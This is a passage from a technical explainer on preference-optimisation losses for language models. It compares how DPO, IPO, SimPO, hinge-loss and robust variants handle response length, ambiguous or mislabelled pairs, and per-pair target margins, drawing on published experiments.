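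Normalisation doesn't remove every incentive to write more. In the earlier example, halving the chance of stopping lowers the log-probability of each response's final token by 0.69. Averaging divides that drop by 200 tokens in the chosen response but only 100 in the rejected one, so the margin still grows in the chosen response's favour, by 0.0035 per token. Lu and colleagues propose multiplying averaged margins by the pair's mean length to restore their usual scale. Here that gives 0.52, almost the same as the 0.50 from summing. The remaining incentive may be one reason why SimPO, despite its normalisation, wrote responses up to 26% longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2.

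Lu and colleagues' preferred remedy, SamPO, keeps the sum but takes it over an equal number of tokens drawn at random from each response. They report much less verbosity than with DPO. But in Ferrara and colleagues' test, SamPO gave longer responses than DPO on the smaller model (421 tokens against 385) and made no clear difference on the larger one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the likelihood of a response enters the DPO loss and reports responses 10% to 40% shorter. All these results are for logistic losses.

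### What averaging does to IPO's target

Averaging over tokens also changes how much IPO's target requires of each token. With a sum, a target of h = 5 requires 25 times as much change per token from a pair of 20-token responses as from a pair of 500-token ones. Averaging removes this imbalance, which is a reason to use it. Hugging Face's trainer has averaged over tokens for IPO and summed for DPO.

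But the same β then sets a much higher target. At β = 0.1, the averaged log-ratios have to differ by 5, which for two 100-token responses means a summed h of 500. To reach it, training would have to make each chosen token about 12 times as probable and each rejected token about one-twelfth as probable, which is impossible for any chosen token that starts with a probability above 8%. The squared loss would then keep pushing throughout training, much like a loss with no finite target. Keeping the equivalent of h = 5 for these responses would require β = 10.

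This could affect the benchmark table. Meng and colleagues print IPO's loss with summed log-ratios, but they based their code on Hugging Face's alignment handbook, so their IPO models may have used averages. They searched β from 0.01 to 1. With sums, the targets would lie between h = 0.5 and h = 50, low enough for many pairs to reach. With averages, even the lowest target would correspond to a summed h of about 125 for a pair of 250-token responses. IPO's finite target would then hardly have restrained the model, and its long responses would be weak evidence about saturation.

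## What does each loss do with ambiguous and mislabelled pairs?

So far, a pair "in the right order" has meant one that agrees with its label, but some labels are misleading. Careful raters would split on an ambiguous pair, and a single label records only one side. On a mislabelled pair, nearly all of them would disagree with the label. The margin should be small for an ambiguous pair and negative for a mislabelled one, so a loss can handle one kind well and the other badly.

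### The best margin for a split vote

Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first of two responses, and let m be the margin in its favour. A label for the second response turns that margin into −m, so the expected loss is

p·f(m) + (1 − p)·f(−m).

At the best margin, the two labels push equally hard in opposite directions. For the logistic loss, this means pσ(−m) = (1 − p)σ(m), which gives the margin from the first section, m = log(p/(1 − p)). For the squared loss, 2p(1 − m) = 2(1 − p)(1 + m) gives m = 2p − 1. For the hinge loss, the two labels push with constant strengths of p and 1 − p between −1 and 1. These strengths don't balance when one label is more common, so the margin moves all the way to that label's target.

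| Share p | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | anywhere from −1 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

The hinge loss treats a 60/40 pair like a certain one. With β = 0.1, its best h for that pair is 10, which multiplies the odds of the majority's choice by 22,000. The best h multiplies those odds by 58 under the logistic loss and by 7 under the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues give the same formulas for the logistic and squared losses. They call these two losses proper because the best margin depends on p in a known way.

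Two less common losses, the truncated squared loss and the Savage loss, are also graded. The truncated squared loss has the same best margin as the squared loss, except that at p = 1 any margin above 1 is as good as a margin of 1. The Savage loss has the same best margin as the logistic loss, because it equals the squared error of the predicted probability σ(m).

### One label hides the split

If a model can set each pair's margin separately, it treats every pair with a single label as unanimous, so only the bottom row of the table applies. The losses can respond to a split in the labels only if training on one pair also changes the margins of similar pairs.

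For example, suppose 100 pairs all contrast a thorough answer with a brief one, and 60 labels favour the thorough answer while 40 favour the brief one. Suppose also that each margin is the sum of a shared part, which all the pairs train, and a private part, which only that pair trains. Under the squared loss and plain gradient descent, the average margin then approaches 0.2 about a hundred times as fast as each pair approaches its own label. At t = 2.3, all 100 margins lie between 0.14 and 0.24, close to the correct value of 0.2. By t = 230, the model has memorised the labels, with 60 margins near 1 and 40 near −1, so the average is still 0.2 but no single margin is close to it.

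The logistic loss behaves similarly, except that the shared part first approaches 0.41 and the memorised margins keep growing. A finite target limits how large the memorised margins get, but doesn't prevent memorisation.

Some evidence suggests that real models share information between pairs in this way. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained a model that gives each pair a "tie weight", which is highest when the pair's margin is close to the running average. On MultiPref, the mean weight was 0.081 for pairs on which human raters were unanimous, 0.090 where raters disagreed and 0.100 where most called a tie. Margins were also smaller on held-out UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had similar quality scores. However, the differences on MultiPref are small, and the training method shrinks the margins of suspected ties, so plain DPO might show a weaker effect.

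### A wrong label acts through the other tail

If a model has learned to prefer the better response from similar pairs that are mostly labelled correctly, a mislabelled pair has a negative margin. The effect of training on that pair then depends on how hard the loss pushes at negative margins, regardless of whether it saturates at positive ones.

| Loss | Push at m = 0 | m = −1 | m = −3 | m = −6 |
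|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared and truncated squared | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 403 |
| Savage | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.086 | 0.005 |

Of the three main losses, the squared loss restrains overshoot most, but it also reacts most strongly to labels the model contradicts. Suppose nine correctly labelled pairs each have a margin of θ. A tenth, mislabelled pair differs four times as much in the same quality, so its margin is −4θ. Minimising the total loss gives these values of θ.

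| Loss | Nine correct pairs alone | With the mislabelled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | no finite value | 0.47 |
| Savage | no finite value | no finite value |

Under the squared loss, one wrong label in ten reduces the margin by 80%. Under the hinge loss, it changes nothing, because the mislabelled pair's gradient has a magnitude of 4 and the other pairs' combined gradient has a magnitude of 9. The wrong label causes only part of the drop under the squared loss. Even with the correct label, the tenth pair would have lowered θ to 0.52, because its own margin would have exceeded the target.

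The squared loss is less sensitive to a mislabelled pair when that pair resembles the others. Correct pairs then settle near m = 1 and the mislabelled one settles near m = −1, where the push on it is twice its starting value. Under the logistic loss, the margins might reach 3 for correct pairs and −3 for the mislabelled one, and the push on the mislabelled pair would then be 1.9 times its starting value.

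A result in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) also makes the two losses look more alike. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters, up to normalisation, flipping a label changes the DPO gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the parameters. A flip always subtracts 1 from the push. At m = 3, a correct label pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.05, and a flipped one pushes it down with a strength of 0.95. Under the squared loss, a flip always subtracts 4. For both losses, the change is twice the push at m = 0.

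### Losses that give up on a pair

The Savage loss never exceeds 1, so no single pair can dominate the total loss. Tang and colleagues didn't inject errors into their labels, so their experiments don't test this protection directly. The drawback is that at m = −3 the push is only a third of its starting value, even if the label is right and the model is wrong. A bounded loss also can't be convex, so the result of training may depend on the starting point.

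Under some bounded losses, such as f(m) = σ(−m), random label flips don't change the best margin. This loss satisfies f(m) + f(−m) = 1, so if a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the expected loss for a pair with a clear preference becomes (1 − 2ε)f(m) + ε, which is just f rescaled and shifted. But if raters split, with a share p preferring the first response, the same algebra gives (2p − 1)f(m) + (1 − p), which keeps falling as m grows whenever p is above 0.5. A loss that fully tolerates random flips therefore pushes the margin of a 60/40 pair up without limit, as it would if the preference were certain.

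The conflict comes from the data as well as the loss. If 90 of 100 labels favor one response, a tenth of raters may prefer the other, in which case the right margin is 2.2. Alternatively, all the raters may agree and a tenth of the labels may be mistakes, in which case no finite margin is large enough. The label counts are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside knowledge of the error rate.

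### Two corrections for a known error rate

With L for the logistic loss and ε for the assumed flip rate, label smoothing mixes in the reversed label:

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m).

For preference training, this method is known as conservative DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed label instead:

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Each correction changes DPO's push, σ(−m), by a constant. Conservative DPO subtracts ε, and robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). The values below use ε = 0.1.

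| Method | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2.2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPO | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.125 |

Conservative DPO is a saturating loss with a target margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Robust DPO doesn't saturate, because its push never drops below 0.125, and its loss has no lower bound. If the model trains on only one pair, robust DPO reaches a margin of 21 in the time DPO takes to reach 5.

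The constant push is justified only as an average over many pairs. When similar pairs share a margin, the extra push from flipped labels cancels part of the extra push from correct ones, leaving exactly the push DPO would exert on clean labels. This is why Chowdhury and colleagues call the loss unbiased. The table shows each method's end result when 10% of the labels are flipped.

| Method | One memorised pair | Shared margin, unanimous raters | Shared margin, 73% agreement |
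|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no finite margin | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| Conservative DPO | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| Robust DPO | no finite margin | no finite margin | 1.0 |

Robust DPO recovers the right value in both shared cases, while conservative DPO further weakens a preference signal that label noise has already weakened. But when the model memorises individual pairs, only conservative DPO stops pushing the margin up.

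For the squared loss, the choice between smoothing and the unbiased correction hardly matters, because both just move the target, which a different β would also do. Smoothing moves it from 1 to 0.8, and the unbiased correction moves it to 1.25. For the hinge loss, the unbiased correction leaves a push of size 0.125 after the margin passes the target, so the loss no longer saturates.

Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that robust DPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. The flip rate is usually unknown, so they suggest choosing it by cross-validation.

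### What happens when researchers flip labels

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested both corrections on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They flipped up to 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained for two passes at β = 0.01. A reward model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the clean labels. The table gives average win rates over three seeds. PLC-DPO and the paper's own method, RW-DPO, estimate which labels are wrong.

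| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO even though it was given the true flip rate, so here a finite target made noise more harmful. This is probably because it moved the model too little. With 30% flips and a shared margin, smoothing lowers the best h for a clear preference from 85 to 32. The model had a lot to gain from moving, since the same starting model won only 22% of UltraFeedback comparisons against DPO in Cho and colleagues' tests. A smaller β might have closed the gap.

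In Luo and colleagues' simulations with a linear model, random flips mainly shrank the logistic fit, and robust DPO restored its scale. The correction cut the relative error in the estimated parameters from 0.63 to 0.41, but the error in their direction was 0.38 with or without it. When the flips depended on a feature of the responses, the error in direction rose to 0.59, and robust DPO again didn't reduce it. IPO's results on biased data in *Robust Preference Optimization* showed that a finite target doesn't solve this problem either.

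Chowdhury and colleagues also included the hinge and squared losses in one test. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. The last column gives the margin at which each loss would settle if all the pairs shared one margin and had a clear preference. The calculation assumes conservative DPO used the true flip rate and IPO had a target of m = 0.5, as in the paper's formula.

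| Method | Mean score after 1,000 steps | Best shared margin |
|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | no finite margin |
| SLiC (hinge) | 0.90 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| IPO (squared) | 0.82 | 0.1 |

DPO on clean labels scored 0.99. The scores follow the margins closely, which suggests that noise hurt mainly by making each loss stop too early. If so, a smaller β would have helped IPO, and its low score isn't evidence that steep tails are harmful. Pushing harder also helps more on a task with one simple goal than in open-ended conversation. On HH-RLHF without injected flips, robust DPO again improved most over the starting Llama 2 model (51%) and conservative DPO least (39%), with DPO at 46%.

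Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, found that conservative DPO scored lower than DPO on MT-Bench at every flip rate from 5% to 75%, using a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. But MT-Bench seems to have measured something other than the preferences in the data, because DPO trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels scored 6.99 on clean data and 6.98 with 75% of the labels flipped. The conservative DPO results are also odd. If ε matched the flip rate, the run with 50% flips would have had no gradient at m = 0 and would have kept the starting model's score of 6.75, but it scored 6.37.

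On human labels, DPO scored 6.72 and IPO 5.48 at the default β, but after tuning they scored 7.18 and 7.11. Most of the difference came from β, as in the experiments on overoptimization.

Label smoothing did help in one study. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B with SimPO and three variants of it. The variant they call rSimPO is SimPO with label smoothing. β-SimPO is based on an earlier method that adjusts β during training, and their own γ-SimPO gives each pair a different offset. The figures are averages of two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and one ArenaHard win rate.

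| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | Loss from 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9% | 24.9% | 23.1% | 3.8 points |
| SimPO with smoothing | 27.1% | 25.9% | 24.1% | 3.0 points |
| β-SimPO | 27.7% | 25.5% | 24.4% | 3.3 points |
| γ-SimPO | 29.0% | 26.3% | 24.7% | 4.3 points |

γ-SimPO had the best scores at every flip rate, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. But it also lost the most when they flipped labels, so its advantage has more to do with its higher starting point. Smoothing reduced the damage slightly. The gap of 0.8 points in the last column is small for benchmarks with a standard error of more than 1 point per score.

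### Can a model find the wrong labels?

A method that could identify mislabelled pairs would not need to discount every label equally. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how accurately this can be done with one label per pair. If a pair's true margin is m and its label has a 50% chance of being flipped, even a method given m must misjudge the label with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|). This error rate is 40% for a pair on which raters split 60/40 and 5% at m = 3. Finding every flip among n pairs requires margins of about log n, or 9.9 for their dataset. At that margin, fewer than one rater in 19,000 would choose the other response.

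RW-DPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely its label is to be right. The weight is exactly 1 unless the model strongly contradicts the label, relative to the spread of all margins. If the weight falls below 0.5, training pushes the pair toward the reversed label. PLC-DPO instead mixes three losses for each pair, which are the usual logistic loss, the same loss with the label reversed, and a loss that is lowest at m = 0. The mix depends on how the pair's margin compares with the running average.

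RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both beat DPO on clean labels at every flip rate, but detecting the flips explains little of the improvement. RW-DPO lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also beat DPO with no flipped labels. They may have corrected errors already in UltraFeedback, or they may only have kept some margins from growing, as a saturating loss does. Testing the squared and hinge losses in the same setup, with β tuned for each, would help separate these explanations.

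Cho and colleagues' experiments support reversing labels more than neutralising them. Removing the reversed loss lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the loss for ties lowered it only to 57.6%. Handling ties mattered more when there were many of them. When 30% of the training pairs had responses with equal scores, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, up from 58.3% without the added ties.

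Cho and colleagues' test with flipped labels is less reliable than Luo and colleagues'. It used one training run per setting and only the 80 Vicuna prompts, which give each win rate a standard error of about 6 points. At flip rates from 5% to 30%, PLC-DPO won 62% to 71% of comparisons with clean DPO, and ROPO, which down-weights or discards suspicious pairs, won 55% to 65%. A baseline named rDPO fell to 27%, but it may not be robust DPO, because Cho and colleagues cite Park and colleagues' paper on length for it.

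### Softening labels during training

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) lets the reward model in RLHF revise its own training labels. In its motivating example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but compare the first with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of going the wrong way. If it does, minimizing the logistic loss pushes the third response's reward infinitely far above the first's.

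In each round, the algorithm first updates the reward model on the current labels. It then moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − b) × old label + b × σ(d),

where d is the current reward gap. If a pair appears often, the model learns its reward gap before the labels have moved much. If a pair is rare, its label drifts towards 50% before the model has learned anything from it.

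In a continuous version of the algorithm, with each pair treated separately, the gap settles where

d = (A/B) × (μ − σ(d)).

Here μ is the original share of labels favouring the first response, B is the speed at which labels change, and A, which is proportional to the number of comparisons, is the speed at which the gap is learned. Suppose A/B is 0.1 for a single comparison and therefore 100 for 1,000 comparisons. The single comparison produces a gap of only 0.05 in either direction. If 73% of the 1,000 labels favour the first response, the gap settles at 0.95, close to its true value of 1. Changing the labels thus gives the logistic loss a finite stopping point that depends on the amount of evidence, whereas a fixed target margin does not depend on the number of labels.

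Zhu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with labels drawn from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that served as the ground truth. Reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes with ordinary labels but kept improving with smoothed ones. When the researchers trained a small language model against each reward model, the true reward fell after a few thousand steps with ordinary labels and kept rising with smoothed ones.

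The test covers ambiguity but not systematic error, because the sampled labels were right on average. If raters consistently favoured the wrong kind of response, the model would learn that preference quickly from many examples, and smoothing would then move the remaining correct labels towards the same preference.

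## Should every pair have the same target margin?

IPO and the hinge loss set the same target margin for every pair, whether the rejected answer contains a small mistake or dangerous advice. Several methods treat pairs differently, nearly all by subtracting a pair-specific offset from the margin inside DPO's logistic loss. Papers often call this offset a target margin, but training keeps widening the margin after it reaches the offset.

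### An offset doesn't cap the margin

With an offset γ, the loss is log(1 + e^(−(m − γ))) and its push is 1/(1 + e^(m − γ)). When the margin reaches γ, the push is still 0.5, the same as plain DPO's at the first step. The table compares an offset of 3 with hinge and squared losses that have a true target of 3.

| Loss | Push at m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, no offset | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.047 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
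| Logistic, offset 3 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.0009 |
| Hinge, target 3 | 1 | 1 | drops to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared, target 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −14 |

The offset makes training push harder at every margin. For a single pair trained alone, the margin reaches 5 at t = 12 with the offset and at t = 152 without it. Late in training the margin is roughly γ + log t, so the offset adds about γ to the margin plain DPO would have reached. Giving pairs different offsets therefore controls how far apart their margins are late in training, but doesn't stop any of them from growing.

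An offset also changes the best margin when raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer one response, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of m = 0.41. With an offset of 3 on every label, it is lowest at m = 2.3.

SimPO is the best-known method with a fixed offset. Sun and colleagues say the offset is meant to enforce a minimum gap between the two rewards. This is accurate, although training keeps pushing the rewards apart after the gap reaches that minimum.

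### Offsets from ratings

When raters or a reward model have scored the responses, the gap between the scores is an obvious choice of offset. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Meta's Llama 2 did this for its reward model, using annotators' ratings of each preference. The margin term made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart.

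DPO with an offset (ODPO), by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, applies the same idea to the language model. A reward model labels each pair and supplies the offset

γ = α × g(score of chosen − score of rejected),

where α sets the strength and g can be any suitable function. With α = 1 and g left out, the offset is the score gap itself.

Another option is to multiply the loss by the score gap. For a gap of 2, this gives a push of 1.0 at m = 0 and 0.013 at m = 5, compared with 0.88 and 0.047 for an offset of 2. The two methods differ most when the scores are nearly equal, because multiplying by a gap near zero removes almost all of the push, while an offset near zero leaves the full push of plain DPO.

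Chittepu and colleagues compared these options on Llama-3.2-3B, trained on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1. The win rates against plain DPO come from a reward model, UltraRM. The last column gives the correlation between the model's margins and the score gaps on held-out pairs. The last two rows are versions of their own method.

| Method | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Correlation |
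|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 11.7% | 0.29 |
| Fixed offset of 1 | 54.9% | 11.7% | 0.29 |
| Score gap as offset | 61.3% | 12.4% | 0.34 |
| Score gap as weight | 53.7% | 11.0% | 0.34 |
| Another pair's margin, random pairing | 62.4% | 14.2% | 0.36 |
| Another pair's margin, iterative pairing | 57.8% | 12.3% | 0.24 |

UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, so Chittepu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an independent reward model. Under that model, the score-gap offset had a win rate of 62.8% and the fixed offset 59.4%. By this measure, most of the improvement over DPO came from a constant that contains no information about individual pairs. The remaining 3.4 points might come from the scores or from a larger average offset, since the raw score gaps weren't adjusted to average 1.

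The correlations also suggest that little information about strength carries over to new pairs. Supplying every training pair's score gap as an offset raised the correlation only from 0.29 to 0.34.

### Comparing one preference with another

Numerical ratings are hard to calibrate, because two annotators who agree on which response is better may still score it differently. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the reward gap between A and B should be the larger one. Their method, DPO-PoP, therefore uses the model's current margin on the weaker pair as the offset for the stronger pair:

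log(1 + e^(−(m of stronger pair − m of weaker pair))).

Training treats the weaker pair's margin as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference on that pair. The offset comes from a slowly updated copy of the model and is clipped to between 0 and 10.

This makes the push last much longer than in plain DPO. Suppose all margins grow together and the slow copy keeps up. The offset then rises as fast as the margin, so the push stays at 0.5 and the margin reaches 10 at t = 20. Under plain DPO, a single pair doesn't reach that margin until about t = 22,000. The clip stops the offset from rising further, but only at a margin of 10, which is h = 100 for β = 0.1. Without the clip, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode.

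Chittepu and colleagues built the comparisons in two ways. Random pairing draws two preferences and labels the stronger one. Only the stronger preference in each comparison gets an update, so strong preferences get more training. Iterative pairing gives every preference the same number of updates by finding weaker ones to compare it with. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 80% with iterative pairing and 71% with DPO. But accuracy didn't fall when they flipped half of the comparisons at random, which removes all their information, so the gain probably came from the pairing scheme.

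To explain why random pairing writes better responses, they derive a bound on the error of a linear model that contains

(1/n) × √(sum of 1/γ² over the n pairs).

A pair with an offset of 0.1 adds as much to this sum as 100 pairs with an offset of 1, and iterative pairing includes more weak preferences. The paper uses the bound only as intuition, because DPO-PoP violates the bound's assumptions. For example, the clip allows offsets of zero, which make the sum infinite.

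The evidence that the comparisons themselves improve responses is mixed. DPO-PoP made twice as many updates as the other methods in the table. None of the others matched its win rate even after a second pass through the full dataset, so extra training doesn't explain that result. Extra training may explain the larger advantage reported on small datasets. With 7,500 preferences, random pairing won 77% of comparisons with DPO and the score-gap offset won 60%, but random pairing had made four to eight times as many updates. With the same number of updates, random pairing won 57%.

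When GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for 5,000 preferences, DPO-PoP had a 62.2% win rate against DPO, and the score-gap offset had a 56.9% win rate. DPO-PoP again had almost twice as many updates.

In another test, the researchers added errors to the labels ranking two preferences by strength, with errors more likely when the strengths were similar. For two preferences whose score gaps differ by 3 points, the ranking is correct 95% of the time at the lowest noise level and only 55% at the highest. DPO-PoP with random pairing won 56% of comparisons with DPO at the lowest level and 59% at the highest. Flipping labels uniformly at random lowered its win rate, so the labels seem to have some value, but DPO-PoP still beat DPO when they were almost uninformative.

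### Offsets from the model's own margins

Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, needs no ratings. For each batch, it chooses the offsets that minimise the average logistic loss plus a penalty of strength τ for unequal offsets. Lowering an offset reduces the loss most on pairs with small margins, so these pairs get smaller offsets and pairs that the model already orders confidently get larger ones.

γ-PO is meant to reduce learning from ambiguous pairs, but it changes the push only modestly. Suppose one pair has a margin of 0 and another has a margin of 3. With a fixed offset of 1, their pushes are 0.73 and 0.12. If γ-PO changed the offsets to 0.8 and 1.2, the pushes would be 0.69 and 0.14, so the ambiguous pair would still get about five times as much.

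Sun and colleagues compare a per-pair offset with label smoothing that varies by pair. Their derivation matches the values of the two losses, but training follows the slopes. A larger offset strengthens the push to widen the margin, while smoothing weakens that push.

They added γ-PO to SimPO and DPO on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average of two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and one ArenaHard win rate.

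| Model | DPO | γ-DPO | SimPO | γ-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7% | 42.0% | 44.1% | 47.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.9% | 21.0% | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.6% | 67.6% | 63.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 45.7% | 40.2% | 46.0% |

The improvement appears in all eight comparisons, and γ-PO adds less than 1% to training time. The paper's headline gain of 4.4% is a relative improvement over the best competing method on each score and amounts to about 1.5 percentage points. γ-PO also adds a setting, τ, that needs tuning, because quality on Gemma rose until τ reached about 20 and then fell.

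### Offsets from differences in meaning

In SA-DPO, Mohri and Zhong scale the offset by how different the two responses are:

γ = τ × (1 − cosine similarity of their embeddings).

An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning, and τ here is a scale factor. For code, the SA-DPO paper suggests edit distance instead. Its consistency theorem favours large offsets, but the paper argues that a large fixed offset would force the model to learn spurious differences between near-synonyms, so SA-DPO gives those pairs a smaller offset.

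The offset can't be negative, however, so SA-DPO pushes every pair at least as hard as plain DPO does at the same margin. It pushes similar pairs less hard only when compared with a loss that uses a larger fixed offset.

This matters for Mohri and Zhong's test on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses. If two responses are interchangeable, the margin should be close to zero, where DPO's loss is 0.69. A much lower loss on these pairs means the model has learned to separate responses it should treat alike. DPO finished with a loss of 0.1695 and a margin of about 1.7, while SA-DPO finished with a loss of 0.003 and a margin of about 6.3. Mohri and Zhong describe DPO's result as stalled and SA-DPO's as perfect convergence, but SA-DPO separated the responses far more than DPO did.

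The two losses aren't directly comparable either, because SA-DPO's implies an offset of about 0.5, which raises the loss at any given margin, while DPO's matches its margin with no offset. That offset is too small to explain the difference in margins. In the one-pair model, an offset of 0.5 gives a margin of only about 2.1 by the time plain DPO reaches 1.7. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as β or the length of training.

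Mohri and Zhong also measured how often the score difference on test pairs exceeded a target margin. The share was 58.0% for DPO, 63.0% for SimPO and 72.3% for SA-DPO, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B. Offsets are meant to widen margins, so this result mainly confirms that the offset in SA-DPO did so. If the target for SA-DPO was its own offset, similar pairs also had an easier target to meet.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is more relevant. The UltraFeedback test set τ to about 3.4 so that the average offset equalled SimPO's fixed offset of 0.7. It split the test pairs at the median semantic distance and also looked at the most ambiguous 20%.

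| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

SA-DPO's advantage over SimPO is about one percentage point on both halves, and much larger on the most ambiguous pairs. If those pairs are a fifth of the ambiguous half, the figures imply that DPO and SA-DPO were about equally accurate on the rest of that half, at 74.8% and 74.3%. If they are a fifth of all test pairs, DPO was more accurate on the rest of that half, at 80.0% compared with 75.7%. SA-DPO therefore seems to help on the closest pairs but not on moderately similar ones.

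The only evidence on written responses is a single comparison with DPO, in which SA-DPO won on 58.5% of 200 conversational prompts, as judged by PairRM, a model trained to rank responses. The standard error is 3.5 points, so the advantage is unlikely to be chance. But the comparison can't show that scaling by distance was responsible, because a constant offset might have done as well. A comparison with SimPO can't isolate the effect of scaling either, because SimPO also drops the reference model and averages over tokens.

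### Correcting negative margins

Plain DPO can also be read as giving each pair its own target margin, set by the reference model rather than chosen deliberately. Yang and colleagues call DPO soft margin ranking because its loss approaches a hinge loss at very large β. The target in that hinge loss is g_ref, the reference model's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which can be negative. At ordinary values of β, DPO still pushes the trained model's gap beyond g_ref.

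Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues estimate that the optimal RLHF policy would favour the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. This figure depends mostly on g_ref, which had a standard deviation of 47, while the reward shifted the gap by only 0.2 on average. Such large gaps are common when responses differ in length, so the 45.5% isn't a clean measure of how badly aligned the reference model was.

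A negative target isn't necessarily a mistake either. If g_ref is −12 and the true reward gap is 1, RLHF's optimum at β = 0.1 has a gap of −2. With labels that reflect how raters split, DPO's optimum is the same. Correcting the sign therefore means changing the objective, which Yang and colleagues do by adding a reward for preferring the chosen response. Their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts the offset

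γ × (1/q(chosen) + 1/q(rejected)),

where γ is now a strength setting and q is the reference model's probability.

For whole responses, this formula gives values that are far too large. The chosen response in the first section's example has a log-probability of −125, so 1/q is about 10^54 and the push would stay at 1 at any margin the model could reach. A usable version needs a different scale, such as average token probability. If the averages were 30% and γ were the paper's 0.25, the offset would be 1.7.

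CPO scored 26.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On ArenaHard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues first damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. In those runs, CPO scored 24% to 28% on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO scored 15% to 17%.

Another of their experiments suggests that removing negative targets isn't the main reason for the improvement. They raised every negative g_ref to zero and otherwise kept the DPO loss. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this model scored 23.9% and CPO scored 34.0%. If the negative targets had been the main problem, this change should have achieved more of CPO's gain. CPO may help largely because it pushes all pairs harder, as any positive offset does.

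### What should the margin measure?

The margin represents the strength of a preference in ODPO and the difference in meaning in SA-DPO. With the logistic loss and no offset, the margin recovers the agreement among raters if there are enough labels.

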